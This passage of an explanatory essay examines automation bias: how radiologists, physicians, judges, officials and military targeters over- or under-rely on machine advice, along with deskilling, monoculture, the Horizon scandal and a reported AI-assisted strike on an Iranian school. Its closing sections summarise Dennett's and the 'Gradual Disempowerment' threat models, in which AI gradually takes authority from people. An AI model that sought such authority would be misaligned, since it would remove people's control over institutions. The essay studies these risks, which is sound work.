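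The clustering also makes asking again less useful. The most reliable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on one try and got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of the questions, so repeating a question would hardly ever have corrected a wrong first answer. Asking a different model is not a fully independent check either. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while few models failed the other three.

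These percentages do not represent everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of the models in their preliminary tests had failed. Even on these questions, someone who followed one of the best models throughout would probably have scored higher than by working alone, since people who attempted the 136 original questions without tools were right 91% of the time.

People and models had trouble with different things. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had some of their lowest accuracy on counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Questions that all four human testers solved were no easier for the models than questions that one tester missed. A user who judges the risk of error by how hard a question feels may therefore check the model's logic and accept its count, when she would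 do better to do the reverse.

Reliability can also vary between tasks within one profession. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 language models on 29 standard medical cases. All the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but performed poorly at differential diagnosis, listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A doctor who trusted a model because of its final diagnoses would trust its lists too much.

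### Replacing your own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what to do with your own reasons once you have heard from someone who knows better. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's judgement should replace them. On her view, if you have good grounds to think that a doctor is more likely than you to diagnose you correctly, you should accept the doctor's diagnosis without weighing it against your own view of the symptoms. You still use your own judgement to decide who counts as an authority. Zagzebski adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority, in which a legitimate authority's instructions replace the reasons a citizen would otherwise weigh.

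The main argument for her view is that deferring is more accurate. A patient who weighs the doctor's opinion against her own will sometimes overrule the doctor, and when she does, she will usually be wrong. For the same reason, the woman who resolved half of her disagreements with the machine in her own favour got 80 answers right instead of 90. The doctor has probably also considered the symptoms that worry the patient, so a patient who adds them to the doctor's opinion counts them twice.

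Other philosophers, including Jennifer Lackey, think you should treat an expert as an adviser, whose opinion is strong evidence to add to whatever else you know. They worry that someone who has set aside all her own reasons could not recognise even an outrageous mistake. Suppose a doctor prescribes ten times the maximum dose printed on the packet. A defender of Zagzebski can reply that such an error is a sign that the doctor is not a reliable authority on this question, so the patient need not defer. But to notice the error, the patient has to use the sort of reason that the doctor's judgement was supposed to replace.

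The valuation formula suggests that each side is right in some cases. The estate agent should have replaced her figure with the program's when r was 0.5, because hers added nothing, but when r was 0 her figure was evidence worth keeping. Your own judgement is worth considering if you know something the expert has not already taken into account. A patient who remembers an allergy missing from her records does, while a patient with a vague feeling about her diagnosis probably doesn't.

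The same dispute arises in research on AI. Raees and Papangelis describe a standard under which a user must tell good advice from bad case by case. This is close to the adviser view, and it rules out the wholesale deference that Zagzebski would allow towards a more reliable source. A user has to decide whether to follow an AI before she knows whether it is right, so Nave's remark that it makes sense to surrender to an AI when it is right does not settle the dispute.

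Zagzebski's view is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a doctor. A patient knows roughly where a dermatologist's authority ends, but a model that answers three versions of a question correctly and fails the fourth has no clear boundary. A user who lets the model's count of the mugs replace her own gives up the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. But if she weighs every answer herself, she will sometimes overrule the model on logic, where people do worst.

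Zagzebski's account also concerns what an authority believes, and it is doubtful that a chatbot believes anything. The argument from accuracy doesn't require beliefs, since people sensibly prefer a thermometer's reading to their own guess even though a thermometer believes nothing. But people also defer to a human expert for other good reasons, such as her professional reputation and her willingness to admit that a question is beyond her. Chatbots are much less likely to give that warning. On the easy questions that the models in Kelly and colleagues' exam failed to answer correctly, they declined to give a definite answer only about 4% of the time.

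## How doctors, judges, officials and soldiers use machine advice

Most people in the chatbot experiments were students or online volunteers with little to lose. A radiologist or a judge has years of training, makes decisions that can change lives, and may have to justify them. Any of these differences might make professionals more careful about following a machine's advice, although pilots in flight simulators showed automation bias too.

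Researchers mostly test professionals on old or invented cases, where a wrong answer hurts nobody. These experiments can show whether training and experience help, but they show much less about the effect of high stakes.

### Radiologists given wrong ratings

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

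| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than radiologists would see from a system in clinical use. The experiment shows that radiologists can be misled but doesn't measure how often this happens in hospitals.

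In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries, in brain scans from 20 cases. They read the same scans with and without an AI, which sometimes raised false alarms by marking harmless variations in the arteries. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false alarms unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers did so 18 times without the AI and 14 times with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times in both conditions, so the false alarms apparently didn't affect them, though 30 readings are too few to be sure.

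An AI can also mislead readers by overlooking a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. Cancers missed in this way are omission errors, like those of Skitka's students. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included unusually many AI errors.

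In another experiment in Sánchez's review, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally. Doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis may simply be inclined to accept a second opinion from any source, rather than overrating machines in particular.

### Physicians with a faulty chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for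 three of the six cases.

About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians who did not know which group was which scored the participants' reasoning.

| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

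Only half of the second group's advice was faulty, so the damage on those cases was probably greater than the averages suggest. But the comparison group had good advice rather than none, so part of the gap may be help that the second group missed, not harm from following errors.

The trial also can't show whether training helped. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so there were no untrained physicians to compare them with. The course may have prevented some errors, but not enough to make faulty advice harmless.

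Physicians can also fail to benefit when a model is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 74% among physicians with only conventional resources and 76% among those who also had GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The trial could have missed a benefit of up to about eight percentage points, but even that would have left the physicians well behind the model. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have prompted the model badly, stuck to their first impressions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted those impressions, but they did not test these explanations. Sticking to a first impression would be under-reliance, but a physician who prompts a model badly may never see any good advice to reject. The physicians in Pakistan received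 prepared recommendations and so did not have this problem, which may be one reason the advice influenced them more strongly.

### Why some aids are easier to use well

AI has helped doctors in large trials of medical screening. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. AI also cut the image-reading workload by 44%. The number of cancers found between screening rounds, which screening may have missed, was no higher with AI.

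Sánchez suggests that the difference lies in how easily a doctor can check the output. When a program marks a spot on an image, a radiologist can look at the spot. Checking a chatbot's fluently written diagnosis, however, takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch, so a physician who could do it reliably would have little need for the chatbot.

This is a hypothesis, since no trial has varied the effort of checking while keeping everything else the same. It fits the difference between the two experiments on false advice about images. The very experienced readers of brain scans could inspect each marked artery, whereas the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study received an overall rating that didn't mark any part of the image. The eye-tracking study illustrates a limit of the hypothesis. A radiologist can check a mark with little effort, but has to read the whole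 image again to check that an AI has missed nothing.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Doctors who rely on an aid might become worse at working without it, which is called deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the lining of the bowel with a camera. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious growths on the screen.

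Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared only procedures done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

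Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers think regular use of the AI may have made doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it.

But the centres also became busier at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply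 because they were busier or more tired. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They might instead have changed their habits.

The centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest declines. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

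In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed the term "skill reallocation". They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to something else. A doctor with AI might spend less effort scanning each frame for growths and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. In their view, this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

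One result is compatible with this. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, from 0.062 per procedure before to 0.063 after. But these growths were so rare that the study could easily have missed a change, and it did not measure where doctors directed their attention. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating".

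If the decline is real, trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI when they compare it with unaided work by doctors who use AI on other days. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with AI and 22.4% without it in the same months, but they had found them in 28.4% before the AI was introduced.

A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

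| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly differently after losing the AI than at the start. Given the margin of error, the experienced group's performance could still have declined by about five percentage points.

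The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, so they may have carried a habit of waiting for its marker into the days without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their measure also ignored polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would not have shown whether doctors had started to miss the smallest ones. A lapse of attention that lasts only as long as doctors keep using AI is different from a loss of skill, but it is still a problem for a hospital that uses AI on most days.

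### Judges who overrule a risk score

Judges often depart from a machine's advice. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied courts in Virginia, which introduced a score predicting whether people convicted of nonviolent felonies would offend again. The state hoped to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges saw the score at sentencing but could disregard it.

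The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores. But judges often departed from the scores and seemed to use them less over time. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that these changes in sentencing reduced reoffending.

Much of the explanation lies in how judges treated young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raised a defendant's score. But judges have traditionally been more lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame for what they do. They kept giving young defendants lenient sentences despite their high scores, so the scheme lost part of its intended benefit.

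Whether the judges were wrong depends on the purpose of sentencing. Following the score exactly would have meant longer sentences for the young. Suppose a man of 20 and a man of 45 commit the same theft, and the score rates the younger man as more likely to steal again. A judge who gives him the shorter sentence has made a mistake if her only aim is to prevent crime. If she also has to decide how much punishment he deserves, she may fully believe the prediction and still have good reason not to act on it.

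A physician and a diagnostic model are both trying to identify the same disease, so a physician who rejects a correct diagnosis has made an error of fact. A judge who departs from a risk score may instead be disagreeing about what is just, so not every departure counts as under-reliance. The formula for weighing an estate agent's estimate against a program's therefore applies to the physician, but it applies to the judge only to the extent that the judge is making a prediction.

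### Officials and advice that fits a stereotype

An official could also follow an algorithm's advice only when it confirms what she already believes about a group of people. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this "selective adherence" and describe three experiments they ran in the Netherlands to test for it.

In the first experiment, 605 people received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that should have made them doubt it. They were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from the algorithm. The second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result. Its participants also followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about a social group, and this was equally true of advice from the algorithm and from the human expert.

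Such a bias may not show in the overall figures. For example, an algorithm at a benefits office might flag equal numbers of claims from two ethnic groups as suspicious, with equal accuracy for both. If staff act on 80% of the flags for one group and 40% for the other, they act on 60% overall. Their review has then introduced discrimination that the algorithm's flags did not contain, although the 60% figure might look like healthy independence.

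The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, and the effect of stereotypes did not appear. It took place soon after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group from before the scandal. The direct evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from ordinary citizens, not officials.

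### Which mistake gets the blame

Professional training alone does not predict whether someone will rely on a machine too much or too little. Radiologists accepted wrong ratings, physicians with GPT-4 benefited little from it even though the model outperformed them, and judges set aside a prediction for reasons not included in the score.

Being responsible for a decision can make deference to a machine attractive. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, told the Science Media Centre that a doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong would have to defend that decision. Agreeing with the AI may feel safer, and a doctor who agrees for that reason is protecting herself from blame, whether or not she thinks the machine is intelligent.

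The law does not clearly favor either following AI advice or rejecting it. Sánchez describes a period in which using AI is not yet standard practice and not using it is not yet negligent. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. According to an opinion article that Sánchez cites, the body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England has received claims in which AI may have played a part.

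This kind of pressure is hard to study in a laboratory, because participants don't risk being sued for misreading an invented case. Doctors may defer more in hospitals than in experiments if fear of blame affects them as Tucker suggests, or less if the danger to a real patient makes them look more carefully.

### Identifying aircraft

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people rely on AI in a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with help from a human or an AI, and measured how the help affected the participants' answers.

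People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

If the pattern reflects cause and effect, a short introduction to AI could make someone more likely to over-rely on it than no introduction. But the researchers only measured what participants knew, so other differences between those who knew more and those who knew less may explain the pattern. The participants were also members of the public. A radar operator has practised the task, works under orders and knows that people may die if she is wrong. The survey cannot show whether those differences would make her more or less likely to over-rely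 on AI.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg published a count of at least 123 children among the dead.

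American forces in the Iran war used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that brings together intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. In the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

The main account of the strike on the Iranian school comes from Bloomberg, which cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) summarises that account in a politically partisan newsletter, under the title *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The title overstates the reported findings, in which over-reliance on AI was one of several contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and staffing cuts. EconoTimes also cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven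 had recommended the school site as a target. Both summaries rely on Bloomberg, so neither independently confirms its reporting.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he too believed a human had made the final decision.

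People may rely on a machine too much even when they make the final decision themselves. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists made the final decision on every mammogram, but the wrong suggestions still misled them. Whether the person who approved the strike relied too much on the machine depends on whether they had the information, time and inclination to reject its recommendation.

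A recommendation from Maven would not be enough to establish over-reliance either. If the records and images of the site were out of date, an analyst using them without AI could have made the same mistake. Checking a machine's conclusion against the data it came from does not help when the data are wrong. To show that people deferred to Maven, investigators would need evidence that someone could have discovered the school but did not look, or had doubts but dismissed them, because the system had recommended the site. O'Connor mentions press reports of ignored warnings. A warning that reached the people choosing targets would be important evidence, but it would not show why they ignored it.

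Speed may have mattered as much as trust. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. That average does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people work at once and planners may have chosen some targets well before the war. But former officials told Newsweek that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. An analyst with too many targets to check may approve a recommendation without much faith in the system that made it. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former State Department official, attributed the error to leaders who "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

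The evidence that could decide between these explanations remains secret. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reported in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* that the Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were calling for the findings to be published. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. It has not published what Maven displayed about the site, how old the images were, who reviewed the recommendation, or how much time they had.

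## What follows when whole institutions defer

When a radiologist accepts a program's wrong rating, a colleague who reads the same scan independently may still catch the mistake. If both follow the program, neither will, and the hospital loses the benefit of a second opinion.

### Nine board members and one machine

Suppose the nine members of a board vote on yes-or-no questions. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one member's mistake tells you nothing about the others. The majority is right when at least five members are. The probability of this is the sum, for every k from 5 to 9, of

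C(9, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(9 − k)

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. The total is about 98%. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If independent voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, their majority becomes more accurate as the group grows.

The board then gets a machine that is right 90% of the time. Any member who follows it becomes more accurate, but if all nine follow it, the board is right only 90% of the time and makes about five times as many mistakes as before. The table shows the cases in between, assuming the machine's errors are unrelated to the members' errors.

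| Members who follow the machine | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% |
| 1 | 98.5% |
| 2 | 98.1% |
| 3 | 96.4% |
| 4 | 93.2% |
| 5 or more | 90.0% |

If one member of a nine-member board follows the machine, the board benefits, because that member's vote becomes more accurate and is still independent of the other eight. With three or more followers, their shared errors hurt the board more than their added accuracy helps it. Once five members follow the machine, the other four can't change the result. The whole board should copy the machine only if the machine is right more than about 98% of the time.

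*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a single authoritative source that many people consult privately. Members of a board would probably know that they were all using the same machine, but nine people who each asked the same chatbot at home might not. They might be impressed by how well they agreed, although their answers would all have come from one source and not from nine separate judgments.

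Consulting several AI models helps only if they fail on different questions. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) cites a paper on this problem in panels of language models, "Nine judges, two effective votes".

### The same applicants rejected everywhere

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same system, by analogy with a farm that can lose its only crop to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled the idea mathematically in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule may look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than less accurate, independent evaluators would.

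*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) is about people who get a bad outcome from every decision-maker. If one employer in ten rejects an applicant by mistake, he can work for one of the other nine, but if all ten use the same faulty program, he may not find work. In Bommasani's tests, systems trained on the same data were reliably more likely to fail the same people. Results were mixed for systems built on the same general-purpose model, and depended on how developers had adapted it.

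Employers might try to avoid this problem by buying from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much this would help. They counted how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On questions with three wrong options, pairs from 71 models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second set, where most questions had nine wrong options, pairs from 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

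Models from the same company tended to make more of the same mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If this continues, the best models will become less useful as checks on each other as they improve.

Random choice is a low standard, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who got the same question wrong would often choose the same answer too. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with people on these questions, so their figures do not show that replacing people with models makes errors more alike.

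They also simulated firms that all had the same vacancy and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms each ranked applicants at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. If all 20 used one model, the same 75% of applicants would get none. When each firm picked a model at random from those in the study, about 20% got none. Using a variety of models therefore left far fewer people without an interview than using one model, but many more than independent choices would have.

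Some of the applicants rejected by every firm would be unsuitable, and twenty firms with perfect judgement would reject them too. Monoculture, where every firm uses the same method, does harm when the people rejected everywhere include some whom a different method would have recognised as suitable.

Peng and Garg, whose work the hiring simulation builds on, argue that monoculture can even benefit applicants on average. If firms agree on whom they want, some applicants get several offers and can choose the job they like best, while about as many people are hired overall. But *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that monoculture also makes outcomes more variable for high-risk individuals.

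### Horizon and the computer that was "always right"

An error that spreads through an institution lasts longer if nobody there has to answer for it. The British Post Office scandal involved an ordinary accounting system, Horizon, which the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Postmasters, who ran branches under contract, had to cover any losses in their accounts. Horizon sometimes showed losses that had never happened.

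The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of Fujitsu, which supplied the Horizon system, discovered before the rollout that it could make errors. Postmasters began complaining almost immediately after the rollout. The inquiry concluded that a number of Post Office employees also knew, or should have known, about the errors, but that the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

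Between 2000 and 2013, the Post Office used Horizon data to prosecute postmasters and branch workers in England and Wales. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought similar cases. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held thousands responsible for losses. Some victims went to prison or went bankrupt. By 2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation.

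The law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. Until 2000, anyone using a computer record as evidence in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this rule, and Parliament agreed. The Post Office had wanted this change, according to the Law Gazette. Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

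A postmaster could in principle have shown otherwise, but she knew only that her accounts did not balance. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence she needed about Horizon's faults.

Even if a system is nearly always right, a loss that it reports may well be false. Suppose it keeps accounts for 10,000 branches, and in one year it reports real losses at ten branches where staff stole money and false losses at ten others. The system is right about 99.9% of the branches, but half of the losses it reports are false. A court that relied on the accounts alone to convict someone at each of those 20 branches would convict ten people of thefts that never happened.

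Overrating the machine only partly explains what happened with Horizon, because some employees knew about its faults. The Ministry of Justice blamed the convictions on "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", in a statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing. But the legal presumption that computers work properly spared the Post Office from having to prove that Horizon did. An organisation that wants to hide a fault can therefore benefit when other people trust the machine, even if it doesn't trust the machine itself.

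Responsibility can also disappear even when everyone is honest. A clerk acts on a program's figure, her manager relies on the supplier's assurances, and each of the supplier's programmers wrote only a small part of the code. If the figure is wrong, they can all truthfully say they expected someone else to check it.

In a consultation that ran from January to April 2025, the government asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It was wary of restoring the old rule because courts now rely on digital material in so many cases, including fraud, rape and driving offences. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude what a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It put breathalyser readings in the second group, although a breathalyser also calculates its result. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining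 access to justice in a digital age* later argued that reform was urgent and that the presumption had always been questionable.

The inquiry has not yet published its detailed account of who knew what. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, wrote in July 2026 that the other five volumes of the report were some months from completion. He first had to give the people and institutions he intended to criticise a chance to respond (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

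### A system that is hard to leave

In 2019, a High Court judge accepted the main claims that 555 postmasters had made about the Post Office's Horizon IT system. The system is still in use, and the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year* reports that the Post Office agreed to pay Fujitsu another £41 million to keep it until March 2027.

In 2012, the Post Office began looking for new suppliers to replace Horizon, but it has since spent more than £600 million on contracts to keep the system running, according to the trade publication Asian Trader. It tried to move Horizon to a new cloud provider but could not afford to solve the technical problems it ran into, according to the BBC's *Post Office paid Fujitsu £95m to extend Horizon*. It then abandoned its own replacement, which had become costly and complex. Part of the contract for the next attempt was still unsigned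 in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026).

The Post Office's Horizon accounting system is a case of reliance with very little trust. The Post Office says it wants to stop using Horizon as soon as possible, but branches need some way to keep accounts and have no other. A government spokesperson blamed past under-investment.

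Institutions that defer to a machine can also lose the skills to work without it. Suppose an insurer buys a program that assesses claims. It then has less reason to train new assessors, and the experienced ones retire. After ten years, nobody there can assess a difficult claim without the program or teach anyone else to. The program may be no better than it was at the start, but giving it up has become much more expensive. The insurer might even stop training assessors before the program arrives, because it expects to need fewer.

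Losing a skill is not always a problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. Whether the loss matters depends on how likely the machine is to fail and how much harm a failure would do. The evidence on whether doctors lose skills through using AI is mixed.

### Programs nobody understands

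Weizenbaum had described this kind of dependence in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He argued that nobody any longer understood large programs that many people had written and patched over the years. In his view, institutions were making decisions by rules that nobody could state, so nobody could take responsibility for them. Their staff also became afraid to change the programs, because any change might break them.

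In 1966 Weizenbaum expected that explaining how ELIZA worked would dispel the illusion that it understood. By 1976 he was worried about programs that nobody could explain, which people might rely on even without believing that the programs understood anything.

Weizenbaum also argued that computers should not make certain judgements, however well they performed. He accepted that a computer could make legal or psychiatric decisions and that some might be correct. But he believed it would reach them on grounds no human being should accept, because it had never lived a human life. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he thought people should not give them tasks that demanded wisdom.

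McCarthy, who had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, called the book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review. He preferred to judge computers by their results, as he did with computer therapy. He also thought that moralising that was both vehement and vague invited authoritarian abuse, because someone would have to decide which uses of computers to forbid.

McCarthy's standard works best when people agree on what counts as a good result, as they usually do in medicine but often don't in sentencing. Disagreement about sentencing makes it harder to show that a computer is a good judge, but it does not establish Weizenbaum's stronger claim that a computer should never be one. A defendant might reasonably prefer a consistent program to a judge who is tired or prejudiced.

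However, a human judge can be asked to explain a defendant's sentence and can be held to that explanation. If no one can understand a program's rules, a court can check the program's record over many cases but cannot tell the defendant why he received his sentence.

### Clueless machines and competent ones

Dennett (2015), the philosopher who proposed the intentional stance, feared in *The Singularity* that people would hand control to machines that can't think, through a series of steps that each made good sense. It would be foolish, for example, to do long sums on paper when a calculator is faster and almost always right. If a diagnostic system proves better than doctors, he argued, doctors will be morally obliged to use it. He thought that talk of superintelligent machines taking over distracted people from this nearer danger.

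Dennett saw nothing wrong with this as long as people did not deceive themselves about the machines and kept their own skills. He expected both conditions to fail. He wrote that people had credited machines with too much understanding ever since ELIZA, and so would always be tempted to ask more of them than they were designed to do. He saw the real danger as "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

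This is the argument about institutions that comes closest to Weizenbaum's "hence perhaps". It holds only if people overrate machines and give them authority for that reason. Most of the evidence for the second step is about individuals. The Americans who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often, but a hospital can test a diagnostic system before buying it instead of relying on impressions.

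Today's models can be highly competent at most of a job and fail unexpectedly at the rest, so "clueless" is also a poor description of them. An institution could judge such a model's general ability correctly and still give it too much authority.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) instead assume that machines are better than people at nearly everything, and argue that this superiority causes the trouble.

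"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse an order. Companies sell coffee to ordinary people because those people have money, which most earn by doing work that somebody needs.

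If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to satisfy them. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose business to a faster competitor without it, and a country may fear that requiring oversight will put it behind its rivals. People who lose influence in one area can also lose it in another, for example if companies that have replaced their workers use their wealth to influence the law. In the worst case, people would be unable to affect what happens to them or even meet their basic needs.

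Kulveit and colleagues suggest that politicians might still formally make decisions while asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Voters would then choose representatives who had little influence over the result.

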